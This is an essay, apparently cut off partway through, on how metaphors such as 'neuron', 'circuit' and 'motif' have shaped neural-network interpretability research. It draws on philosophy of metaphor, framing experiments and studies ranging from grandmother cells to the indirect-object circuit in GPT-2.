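# How guiding metaphors have steered interpretability research: neuron, circuit, microscope, biology and dictionary

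## What does it mean for a metaphor to guide research on neural networks?

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image generators and most other current AI. A training procedure, not an engineer, produces the rules a network follows, in the form of a very large collection of numbers, and researchers then have to work out what the numbers do. They have borrowed words from older sciences to describe this work. They call the elements of a network "neurons", groups of them "circuits", their tools "microscopes" and their subject a kind of "biology". One influential method yields what they call a "dictionary".

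A guiding metaphor, or framing, is a comparison with something more familiar that suggests what to look for, which methods to use and what would count as an answer. Someone who thinks of a network as a circuit board, for example, will probably start by tracing the wires. Some of these metaphors may have steered the research, while others may be handy labels for work that would have happened anyway. Telling the two apart takes some knowledge of how networks compute and how metaphors work in science.

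### A network small enough to do by hand

Suppose a network receives two numbers, 3 and 1. Its first layer has two neurons, A and B. Each neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, a fixed number belonging to that connection, and adds up the results. (Real networks usually add a constant as well.) Neuron A has the weights 2 and −1, so its sum is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Neuron B has the weights −1 and 1, so its sum is −3 + 1 = −2. In many networks, including this one, a neuron outputs zero if its sum is negative, so A outputs 5 and B outputs 0. These outputs are the neurons' activations. The second layer has one neuron, C, with a weight of 1 on A and 4 on B, so it outputs 1 × 5 + 4 × 0 = 5.

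If we swap the inputs so that the network receives 1 and 3, A's sum is −1, so it outputs 0, while B outputs 2 and C outputs 8. This changes the activations but not the weights, which change only during training. A training program repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how wrong the output is, and nudges every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

A layer's activations together form a vector. In this example, neuron A's activation is 5 and neuron B's is 0, so the vector is (5, 0), a point on graph paper five steps along A's axis and none along B's. A's axis is one direction on that paper, and the slanted line that goes 0.6 along A for every 0.8 along B is another. The point's distance along the slanted line is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3. A neuron multiplies and adds its inputs in the same way, so a neuron in the next layer can respond to a slanted direction as easily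 as to a single neuron, and the arithmetic gives single neurons no special status.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in the space of activations. A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Graph paper has room for only two directions at right angles, but a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number that are almost at right angles, so features can overlap without interfering much. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" both for something in the world, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge, and for the network's internal representation of it.

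A large language model does this same kind of arithmetic with billions of weights, often hundreds of billions. Nearly all such models are transformers, a design from 2017. The program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through dozens of layers. In each layer, an attention step first brings in information from earlier positions in the text, so that the vector for "it" can pick up something about the noun "it" refers to. A block of neurons much like A and B then works on each position separately. At the end, the model gives a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

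### Why having every number is not enough

Anyone with a model's weights can read each one exactly, record every activation and rerun the same input as often as they like. No neuroscientist has ever had that kind of access to a brain. Even with it, researchers still have to explain how the model works.

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) explain that one could in principle write out a whole language model as a single mathematical function, which would be correct but wouldn't help anyone understand why the model gave a particular answer. With a mechanical clock, by contrast, you can open it and watch the parts push each other. They also warn against the Re-description Fallacy, which is to treat "it only predicts the next token" or "it is only matrix multiplication" as settling what goes on inside a model. Both descriptions are true whether the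 model works out an answer or has memorised it.

They want instead a mechanistic explanation, one that identifies the parts of a system, what each part does, and how the parts together produce the behaviour. To get one, they intervene, which means changing something inside the system and seeing what happens to the output. In the tiny network, with inputs 3 and 1, setting A's activation to zero drops C's output from 5 to 0, while setting B's to zero changes nothing. Researchers call this ablation, and here it suggests that A drives C's output and B has no effect. With inputs 1 and 3, the result is reversed, so even in a network of three neurons, which part matters depends on the inputs.

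Researchers can also find information inside a network that the network never uses. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond had represented the word.

Before researchers can intervene on part of a network, they need an idea of what the parts are, and metaphors can influence that idea. The candidates in a large model include single neurons, groups of them, directions, attention steps and entire layers. Williams and colleagues examine the common phrase "carving neural networks at their joints", which implies that a network has natural pieces, as a carcass does. A researcher who believes this and gets two different sets of pieces from two runs of a method will conclude that something has gone wrong. The phrase therefore affects whether a result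 looks like a failure, whether or not the belief is correct. Williams and colleagues think the assumption is open to question, since biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems without asking which is the true level, and different ways of dividing a network might suit different purposes.

### How a metaphor can do more than decorate

An old view, which goes back to followers of Aristotle, holds that a metaphor is a decorated literal statement, so a scientist could replace it with the plain version and lose nothing. The philosopher Max Black (1977), in *More about metaphor*, rejects this view and defends what he had earlier named the interaction view. When somebody says that man is a wolf, the listener uses what they associate with wolves, such as hunting and hunger, to sort what they know about people. This emphasizes some facts and hides others, so that people notice a likeness they had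 not already seen. Godfrey Smith, in a thesis on theories of metaphor, adds that for Black both terms change their meaning in the process. The meaning of "neuron" has changed in this way, and in machine learning papers the word now refers to something that outputs a number.

Black also has a joke about a clever child who hears his father, a scientist, mention a "field of force" and asks who ploughs it. Ploughing obviously doesn't carry over, but with a new comparison it is often hard to tell what does. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse offered a way to keep track in her 1960s book *Models and Analogies in Science*. Her example was the picture of a gas as a crowd of billiard balls. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities, such as the fact that molecules and balls both move and collide. The negative analogy consists of the known differences, such as colour, which balls have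 and molecules lack. The neutral analogy is everything not yet known either way. Hesse thought the neutral analogy made a model worth having because new predictions come from it.

Her scheme fits the artificial neuron well. On the positive side, an artificial neuron and a brain cell both receive signals through many connections of different strengths and pass a result on to others, and learning changes those strengths. The negative side includes many differences. A brain cell sends pulses spread out over time, while an artificial neuron outputs a single number for each input. A brain cell mostly either excites the cells it connects to or inhibits them, while an artificial neuron can have a positive weight to one neighbour and a negative weight to the next. An artificial neuron also has no chemistry.

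At first, it was an open question whether a single unit stands for a single thing that a person could name. Early research on image classifiers suggested that it might, as Williams and colleagues recount, with units that seemed to encode "red" or "vertical edge". As models grew, researchers began to doubt this match between neuron and feature. The question could only be settled by experiments, not from the definition of an artificial neuron, and the word "neuron", with its history in brain science, gave people a reason to run them.

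Richard Boyd, another philosopher of science, distinguished two kinds of scientific metaphor in his 1979 essay "Metaphor and Theory Change," and the distinction matters for the rest of the vocabulary. Some metaphors are teaching aids, such as the atom as a tiny solar system, because physicists can say what they mean without them. Others help to constitute a theory, because scientists do not yet have literal words for what they are trying to describe. Boyd's main examples came from psychologists who spoke of the mind in terms of computers. He thought such metaphors could be respectable science, as a starting point for finding out exactly what the likeness consists of.

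By this standard, "neuron" is a mixed case. Its arithmetic has a complete literal description, given above, and many researchers just say "unit". The metaphor is harder to replace when researchers ask what a neuron represents or what its function is. "Circuit" seems closer to what Boyd had in mind, since researchers adopted the word before anyone had settled what would count as a circuit.

### Do people reason differently with a different metaphor?

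These philosophical claims may not hold in practice. People might reach their conclusions in some other way and pick a metaphor afterwards to describe them. In *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, Gentner and Gentner (1983) called this the Surface Terminology hypothesis and tested it against the Generative Analogy hypothesis, which holds that people use the comparison to draw their conclusions.

They chose electricity because people commonly picture it either as water flowing through pipes or as a crowd moving through passages. In a simple circuit, one battery drives current through one resistor, a component that hinders it. The question is how the current changes when a second battery or a second resistor is added, either in line with the first (in series) or side by side with it (in parallel).

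| Second component | Current | How to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Battery in series | Rises | Water: one tank on top of another doubles the height, and so the pressure |
| Battery in parallel | Stays the same | Water: two tanks side by side are no higher than one |
| Resistor in series | Falls | Crowd: everybody has to get through two gates in a row |
| Resistor in parallel | Rises | Crowd: two gates side by side let twice as many people through |

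Picturing electric current as water makes batteries easy to understand but resistors hard, because two narrow pipes look like two obstacles however they are arranged. Resistors are easier to understand if current is pictured as a crowd, but nothing in a crowd behaves much like a battery. One person the researchers interviewed used the water picture and wrongly predicted less current with parallel resistors. When the interviewer suggested thinking of a crowd, the person quickly got it right.

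In the first experiment, 36 students answered the four questions and then reported how they had pictured electricity. Gentner and Gentner analysed the seven who had consistently thought of a fluid and also understood how water behaves, and the eight who had consistently thought of moving objects. As predicted, the fluid group did better on batteries and the moving-objects group did better on resistors. This is thin evidence, because there were only fifteen people and they chose their own pictures, so the groups may have differed in other ways too. Gentner and Gentner report the effect as significant at the 5% level, but their test statistic of 4.53 is below the usual cutoff for a test of that size, which is about 4.67.

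To deal with the problem of choice, the second experiment taught each of 18 people one picture: water from a pump, water from a raised tank, or a crowd of mice urged on by a loudspeaker. As predicted, the mouse group did better on parallel resistors. In 93% of their answers the current was at least as high as with one resistor, against 63% for the two water groups. The tank group was also predicted to do better on parallel batteries, but it did no better than the rest because its members did not understand tanks. When asked directly about water, they got only 35% of the questions right. People can carry over from an analogy only what they know about its familiar side, which should worry any computer scientist who borrows from neuroscience after seeing only a textbook diagram.

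In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city, Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it. The statistics were the same in both versions. When asked what the city should do, 74% of the beast group proposed enforcement, such as more police or jails, compared with 56% of the virus group. The virus group was more likely to propose measures involving schools and jobs. Only 15 students said the metaphor had influenced their answer, while most cited the statistics.

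In later experiments, changing the word "beast" to "virus" was enough to produce the effect. Having people supply a synonym for either word before they read a report containing neither had no effect, so the word did not work merely by bringing hunting or medicine to mind. Asked which issue to investigate further, 40% of the beast group picked the police or the prisons, against 22% of the virus group. This difference vanished when the metaphor came in the last sentence of the report. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor has to come early because people fit what they read next into it. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) give much the same account in a review of framing research, though Thibodeau is a co-author.

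In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) failed to replicate the effect. They ran four experiments, one in Dutch and three in English, and added a condition that the original lacked, in which crime was simply a "problem". Their participants ranked five given policies instead of writing their own. The last experiment had 1,026 participants, enough to detect a small effect, but showed no sign of one. On a scale from 0 for reform to 2 for enforcement, the averages were 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the plain problem. In the two experiments that measured opinion before and after, reading about crime made people more favourable to enforcement, whatever the wording.

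Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see one of the five policies differently. In 2011 people rated "neighborhood watch" programmes as closer to enforcement, but in 2014 a new sample rated them as closer to reform. With that option recoded, the effect reappeared both in the data that Steen and colleagues had collected and in a new experiment. Recoding after a null result can let researchers find what they expect, so a further experiment that left out the disputed option provides better evidence. It asked 521 people to choose between police patrols and school reform, and 61.0% of the beast group chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of the virus group.

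That difference is real, but it is much smaller than in 2011 and comes from a different task. The original paper said that one metaphor could shift opinion by more than the gap between Democrats and Republicans. In the 2015 experiment, the metaphor shifted opinion by about 8 percentage points, and the gap between the parties was about 22.

Metaphors probably do change how people reason, but modestly and only under some conditions. It is hard to say how far this applies to scientists. The participants in these experiments were not experts on the subject and spent only minutes on it, whereas a researcher spends years on a subject and runs into results that don't fit the metaphor. But most of a researcher's work is choosing what to investigate next, and that was one of the choices the beast and virus metaphors affected.

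### How to tell steering from decoration

Laboratory studies can show that metaphors are able to steer people, but determining whether a particular metaphor steered a particular field requires historical evidence on four questions.

A metaphor guides research when it leads people to look for particular things. The evidence for this is experiments and tools that make sense only if one takes the metaphor seriously. A metaphor can also leave blind spots, which are things it gives researchers no reason to look for. Parallel resistors were a blind spot for people who thought of electricity as flowing water.

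A good metaphor makes it easy to overclaim, that is, to say more than the evidence supports, and makes the overclaim hard to spot. Suppose a researcher finds a unit that is active for pictures of dogs and calls it a dog neuron. The name implies that the unit's job is to detect dogs. But the evidence may only show that it was active for the dogs in one set of pictures, and it may be active for car bonnets too.

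When people find that a metaphor's likeness fails somewhere, they can drop the claim, narrow it, or stretch the word until it covers everything. The neuroscientist Romain Brette gives an example of stretching in his blog series *What is computational neuroscience?*, using the claim that the brain runs algorithms. The claim is interesting and may be false if an algorithm is a definite sequence of steps. But if the word means whatever happens between the senses and the muscles, the claim is true of any brain and explains nothing.

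The hardest question to answer is whether the same work would have happened without the metaphor, since faster computers, funding and the habits of a close-knit community could all have led to the same research. Useful evidence includes similar work done under another name and methods that came before the metaphor that supposedly inspired them. Researchers' own accounts of what influenced them deserve less weight than one might expect, given that 97% of the students who read about Addison did not name the metaphor.

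## What did calling the units neurons lead researchers to expect of them?

Artificial neurons began as a simplified account of real ones. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) made five assumptions so that they could describe the behaviour of connected brain cells in formal logic. A cell either fires or stays silent. It fires if a fixed number of its inputs are active at nearly the same time, but a single active inhibitory input stops it. The only delay that matters is at the junctions between cells, and the wiring never changes.

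They knew that some of this was false. In real tissue, a cell's threshold shifts after it fires, and learning changes the connections. They argued that an imaginary net of unchanging cells could behave the same way as a real one, but warned readers not to treat it as a factual explanation.

A cell that is either on or off can stand for a sentence that is either true or false, so the cells in this theory had meanings from the start. McCulloch and Pitts gave the example of an illusion in which a cold object feels warm when it briefly touches the skin. They drew a small net in which one cell's firing means "heat" and another's means "cold". The heat cell fires if the skin's heat receptor has just fired, or if its cold receptor fired and then stopped. They also proved that for any pattern of activity in a net, except complete silence, one could construct a single cell that fires when that pattern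 occurs and at no other time, but the proof did not establish whether brains contain such cells.

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt dropped the assumption of fixed wiring. His perceptron, an early learning machine, had connections with adjustable strengths, or weights, and a rule for adjusting them after a mistake. Later researchers replaced the on-or-off output with a graded one, so that a training program could calculate how a slight change to any weight would affect the error. Units in current networks keep little of the cell beyond the weighted sum of their inputs, and an inhibitory input can no longer veto the output. Researchers still call the units neurons and still ask what each one stands for.

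### The idea that one cell stands for one thing

Physiologists had good reason to ask what a real cell responds to. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues, including McCulloch and Pitts, reported nerve fibres from the frog's eye that responded to small dark objects moving across its view, as a fly would. In the same year David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described cells in a cat's visual cortex that responded to a bar or edge at one particular angle. Their method became standard. The experimenter records from one cell and shows the animal different stimuli until one makes the cell fire strongly. This is called the cell's preferred stimulus. The experimenter then varies it gradually, for instance by turning the bar, and plots the responses as a tuning curve.

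Horace Barlow, another physiologist, generalized such findings into a doctrine in 1972. He proposed that perception depends on a few active cells in a very large population, each corresponding to something about as complex as what a single word names. A whole scene would still take many cells, as a description takes many words. The extreme version is a cell that fires only for your grandmother. Lettvin had named it the "grandmother cell", after a comic story he told his students.

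The best-known evidence for anything like it came decades later. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded neurons in eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. Each patient first looked at about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. In a later session, the team showed the patient several different views of each person, landmark, animal or object that had set off a response.

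One unit in a patient's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, fired for all seven pictures that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself. It fired weakly or not at all for the other 80 pictures, including ones of her with Brad Pitt. A unit in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and her written name, which looks nothing like her face.

These were the most striking cases out of many. The electrodes picked up 993 units, 650 of which were clusters of cells the team could not separate. Among the 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded consistently to different views of the same person, building, animal or object.

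Quian Quiroga and colleagues declined to conclude that one cell codes for one thing. Eight of the 51 units responded to more than one individual or object, and half an hour of pictures covers a tiny part of what a person can recognise. They also thought they had found the cells too easily for one cell to code for one thing. A session recorded about 47 units and used about 89 pictures, so if each cell responded to only one person, finding a picture that matched one of the cells would have taken enormous luck. The cells probably respond to other things too. The title of New Scientist's *Why your brain has a Jennifer Aniston cell* (2005) included none of these caveats.

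### Looking for the same cells in networks

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) name the grandmother neuron as their inspiration and ask whether a network could develop one for faces without labelled examples. They trained a network to reconstruct 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos, which took 1,000 machines three days. They then tested each neuron as a face detector on 37,000 pictures, about a third of them faces. The best neuron was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". The best neuron for cats, which became the famous one, scored about 75% on a similar test.

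The researchers borrowed their tests of the face neuron from physiology. To find its preferred stimulus, they looked at the test pictures that activated it most and had a program adjust an image to maximize the activation. Then they enlarged, shifted and turned faces and plotted the response. These tests are good evidence about what the neuron responds to, but they can't show whether the network uses it. The paper also suggests, informally, that a baby could in principle learn to group faces just by seeing many of them. A detector that is wrong on nearly one picture in five is weak evidence for this, but calling it a neuron probably makes the evidence seem stronger.

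In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a model to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, then trained a simple classifier to tell good reviews from bad using the activations of the model's 4,096 units. They found their neuron when they checked which units the classifier relied on and one stood out. A cut-off on that unit alone sorted 92.30% of a standard set of film reviews correctly, against 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. When they fixed the unit at a positive value, the model wrote favourable reviews, and at a negative value it wrote mostly unfavourable ones. This control over tone doesn't mean that no other units carry information about it. Donnelly and Roegiest later removed the unit and found that a classifier could still detect sentiment almost as well from the remaining ones.

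The comparison with the brain is most prominent in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), in which Goh, Olah and colleagues studied CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions. They found a neuron that responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". For another neuron, which responded to Donald Trump, they hand-labelled about 650 images that activated it to different degrees, much as a physiologist would plot a tuning curve. More than 90% of the images at the highest activations were related to Trump, and images at lower activations included associates such as Mike Pence. The researchers judged 76% of a sample of 50 neurons from one layer to be interpretable and another 18% to be polysemantic.

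Goh and colleagues avoided the phrase "concept neurons" because they thought it might lead people to read too much into the neurons. CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with a combination of neurons rather than one neuron each. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that CLIP can often tell that a photograph shows San Francisco, although the researchers searched for a San Francisco neuron and never found one. Someone who followed the neuron metaphor and looked only at single neurons would have missed that knowledge.

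The word "neuron" may not have led to all of these findings. It probably led to the face neuron, since Le and colleagues gave the grandmother cell as the reason for their search. But Radford and colleagues mostly write "unit", and they found theirs by inspecting a classifier. With CLIP, the comparison seems to have come after the discovery. The paper credits Gabriel Goh with first finding the neurons and Nick Cammarata with drawing the connection to the brain, which became the article's framing. *Trading places*, a commentary in The Transmitter, adds that machine learning researchers often reinvent the tools of neuroscience without meaning to borrow them. A network's activations also come as a list with one entry per unit, so researchers might well have examined the units one by one whatever they called them.

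### Removing the units that seem to mean something

A neuron that responds to cats may still contribute nothing to recognising them. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, using three image classifiers: one for handwritten digits, one for small photographs in ten categories, and a larger one for ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They scored each unit's selectivity with a measure adapted from neuroscience, which takes the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, subtracts its average for all the other classes, and divides the result by the sum of the two averages. A unit that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else scores (9 − 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.8. Scores range from 0, for a unit that responds equally to every class, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one.

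Morcos and colleagues then ablated units one at a time and measured how much worse the network became. If selective units were more important, removing them should have done more damage. In the digit network, the correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, close to zero. In the network for small photographs it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage, though almost all of that effect came from the early layers. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

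Morcos and colleagues also found that networks trained on pictures with shuffled labels, which can only be memorised, broke down faster than others as the researchers removed units. Of 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled photographs, the five that did best on new pictures withstood the removals better than the five that did worst. Heavy dependence on individual units therefore seems to be a sign that a network has memorised its examples instead of finding the pattern in them. The researchers warned that methods built around highly selective units, including the search for a preferred stimulus, may mislead.

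The argument has two weaknesses. First, as Morcos and colleagues point out, they measured selectivity for classes such as "cat" and not for features such as "curved edge". A unit that detects curves could help with cats, cups and wheels but score as unselective. Second, removing one unit at a time shows little if several units do the same job, because the others compensate. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Amjad and colleagues confirmed the original result for single units, but when they removed many units together, selectivity appeared to help.

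Other experiments also gave mixed results. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes a test that looked at the worst-hit class instead of overall accuracy. Some selective units proved critical for one class, while many others were unimportant. In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020), removing unselective units did more harm than removing selective ones, but the best networks contained both kinds. For language models, however, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) cites work by Dalvi and colleagues in which units selective for linguistic features mattered more than the rest. A unit's selectivity for a class is therefore a poor guide to how much the network needs it, though this doesn't prove that selective units are useless.

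### A neuron with three apparent meanings

After Morcos and colleagues studied whether meaningful neurons matter, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) asked in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* whether neurons that seem meaningful really are. BERT is a language model from 2018, and the version they used turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, which comes out of the final layer. They called each number a neuron, which is a looser use of the word than usual. To interpret a neuron, they ran a large collection of sentences through the model and read the ten that gave it the highest values.

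Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they began with a date and described an event. Among sentences from novels, they described somebody pulling out an object, such as a document or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who looked at only one of these collections would have found a convincing interpretation and had no reason to doubt it.

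Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated the exercise with 25 randomly chosen neurons and 33 random directions in 768 dimensions. Two people read each set of ten sentences and noted any pattern. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions, compared with 14% of the sets of randomly drawn sentences. Across four collections of text, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. By this test, BERT's neurons were no more meaningful than random directions.

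Their explanation is mainly geometric. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, and each collection of text occupies its own region of the space. Similarly, the northernmost towns in Norway are mostly fishing ports and the northernmost in Italy are Alpine villages. The top ten in each country have something in common, but north doesn't mean fishing or skiing. The readers also varied in how readily they saw patterns. One reported 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another reported 40 patterns in 25 sets.

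Some words became steadily more or less common along a neuron's axis in all four collections, and did so more often than chance would explain. The paper therefore does not conclude that BERT's directions are meaningless. It shows that the preferred-stimulus method failed when applied to text, where it meant reading a neuron's meaning off its top examples.

### Stricter tests for a neuron's meaning

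A year before the BERT paper, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had acknowledged the sceptics in *Zoom In* and offered a stricter way to establish what a neuron does. Their main example was a family of neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that appeared to detect curves. Each responds to a curve at a different angle, and together they cover all 360 degrees.

The researchers used a program to build images that activated these neurons as strongly as possible, and the images contained curves. They looked at real photographs, including ones that activated the neurons only moderately. They also drew artificial curves with different angles and backgrounds, and found that straight lines and sharp corners had little effect. When they rotated a picture, one neuron's response faded and the next neuron in the family began to respond. Olah and colleagues say that several of these methods are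 standard in visual neuroscience.

Their other tests depend on access that no physiologist has. They read the weights coming into the neurons and found them arranged to detect a curve. They followed the outgoing connections to neurons that detect circles and spirals, which could be expected to use curves. Finally, they set all the weights for a curve detector by hand, based on how they understood it to work, and the result behaved much like the original.

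This evidence answers much of both warnings. Artificial curves don't come from a collection of photographs, so a neuron's response to them can't be an accident of the collection. The outgoing connections are evidence that later neurons use the curve detectors, however selective the detectors are for particular classes. Olah and colleagues still could not rule out that something else occasionally activates these neurons, and many of the smaller weights remained unexplained. Some of the tests also take far more work for a neuron that detects dog heads than for one that detects curves.

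Text is harder still, because nobody can write a graded series of sentences the way one can draw a graded series of curves. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) tries to avoid the BERT illusion by choosing neurons tied to one particular next token and using text from varied sources. It concedes that the illusion could return if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2025), Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt found that neither a neuron's direct effect on the output nor its overall contribution revealed its function. When they isolated the effect each neuron has through later attention steps, it was significant for fewer than 2% of images. Measuring the overall damage from removing a neuron could easily miss an effect that rare.

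Most of these results date from between 2011 and 2021 and come from networks that are tiny by 2026 standards, so the percentages are no guide to a current language model. Researchers have since moved from studying neurons to studying directions, though some returned to neurons in 2026. One reason for the move was already visible in InceptionV1, where some neurons were polysemantic, possibly because of superposition. Olah and colleagues pointed out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them has 25 possible interpretations. This was a serious problem for them because they most wanted to study the connections, in groups they called circuits.

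## What does the word circuit promise, and do networks bear it out?

The word "circuit" comes from electronics, where it means a set of components joined by wires. An engineer with the diagram can usually work out what a device does and predict the effect of cutting a wire. Olah and colleagues wanted diagrams like this for neural networks. By the time they adopted the word, though, decades of use in neuroscience and biology had loosened its meaning.

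Around 1900 the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal added arrows to his drawings of brain cells to show which way he thought signals travelled. In *The Brain as Circuit*, Terrence Sejnowski credits these arrows with giving neuroscience its basic picture of the brain, but he points out that a wiring diagram is static, while what a brain does depends on the signals passing through it, and its connections change strength as the animal learns. He adds that damage to one strip of the cortex can paralyse an arm, but this doesn't explain how the strip controls the arm.

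Biologists then applied the word to genes. A bacterium switches its genes on and off with proteins called transcription factors, some of which control the genes for other transcription factors, so the genes and factors form a network. Uri Alon's textbook *An Introduction to Systems Biology* describes such networks as circuits built from a few recurring patterns, or motifs. *Book Review*, an essay on the second edition, reports that his network for the bacterium E. coli has 424 nodes and 519 connections. The feed-forward loop, a pattern in which one factor controls a second and both control a third, occurs 42 times in it, compared with about 1.7 times in a random network.

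The essay opens with an electrical engineer who refused to analyse a circuit that a computer had evolved, because nobody had designed it for humans to understand. The reviewer once thought the same about organisms and neural networks, but changed their mind partly because of Alon's book. Evolution seems to have reused a small number of designs that people can understand, even though it doesn't select cells for being understandable. Anyone who wants to read a trained network has to hope that training does something similar.

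### How a network detects curves

Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of a network, made up of some of its features and the weights that connect them. Many of the circuits they study have fewer than a dozen features. In their main example, they explain how the curve detectors in InceptionV1 work.

A curve detector gets most of its input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. The weights from one simple curve detector to one full detector form a 5 × 5 grid, with one weight for each relative position in the image. If both detectors respond to the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid trace a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The full detector therefore adds up evidence that short pieces of curve lie along a longer one. If the simple detector responds to the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative,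 so a curve that bends the opposite way lowers the total. The grids for detectors at other angles show the same pattern, rotated.

The researchers tested this account by setting a detector's weights by hand. Olah says in his talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that they wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) found in *Curve Circuits* that the hand-made detectors respond much like the natural ones to artificial curves of many sizes and angles. The hand-made detectors work less well with colour and texture. Nobody could have written the program after merely noticing that certain neurons are active when curves are present, so this is strong evidence that the algorithm can detect curves, but weaker evidence that the trained network does nothing else.

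Another circuit in InceptionV1 has two mirrored pathways, one for dog heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each inhibits the other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way. If this account is right, damaging one pathway should cause errors on animals facing that way. Olah reports that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals facing right. Olah and colleagues regard such tests as the main attraction of circuits, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights, and that prediction can turn out to be wrong.

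They call the arrangement of separate pathways that later merge a motif, a term from systems biology. The word does not seem to have led them to the patterns. According to their credits, Gabriel Goh discovered the first of what they "now call motifs", and Nick Cammarata introduced the connection to systems biology. They did not compare their patterns with a random network, as Alon did, and it isn't obvious how they could. E. coli's network has barely more connections than nodes, so the presence of a connection is informative. In a neural network, most neurons connect to a large share of the previous layer, and only the strengths differ. Olah lists this as an open problem.

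### Software with the names removed

Olah's talk also compares the task to reverse engineering software. A programmer writes source code with helpful variable names, and a compiler turns it into machine instructions without them. Reverse engineering means working back from those instructions to something readable. Olah shows a piece of code in which the definitions of variables such as "is_dog" and "is_wheel" are all question marks. Researchers have to fill these in by finding out what each neuron responds to before they can read the weights as the program's logic. In 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues applied the same comparison to their work on transformers.

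Taken at face value, these comparisons suggest that a behaviour depends on a few parts, each with one job. They also suggest that the wiring stays the same during testing, that each circuit has clear boundaries, and that there is one correct diagram. Circuit boards mostly fit this description because engineers build them that way.

Olah and colleagues promised less than this. They called their claims about circuits speculative, and they had already found neurons that detect more than one thing. One layer of InceptionV1 contains a neuron that detects cars, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Their ambition was still large. *Curve Detectors*, a companion article, says that if every neuron were meaningful and the connections between neurons formed meaningful circuits, there would be a path to reverse engineering networks completely, though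 it adds that not every neuron is meaningful.

### Choosing between Mary and John

The best-known circuit in a language model completes sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, gets this right.

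Wang and colleagues studied attention heads. Each attention layer in a transformer has several heads that run in parallel, and each head determines which earlier positions to read from and what to copy. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 in all. The parts of this circuit are therefore components of the model, whereas in InceptionV1 they were features. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is coarser.

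They worked backwards from the output, first finding the heads that affect the answer directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on. For each test, they ran the model on a sentence about Mary and John but replaced what one head sent along a chosen route with what it would have sent for a sentence with three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" fell, the route mattered. The circuit they found has 26 heads in seven groups.

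| Group of heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token | Detect that "John" has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | Do the same by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
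| Negative name mover | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Copy "Mary" if researchers remove the name movers |

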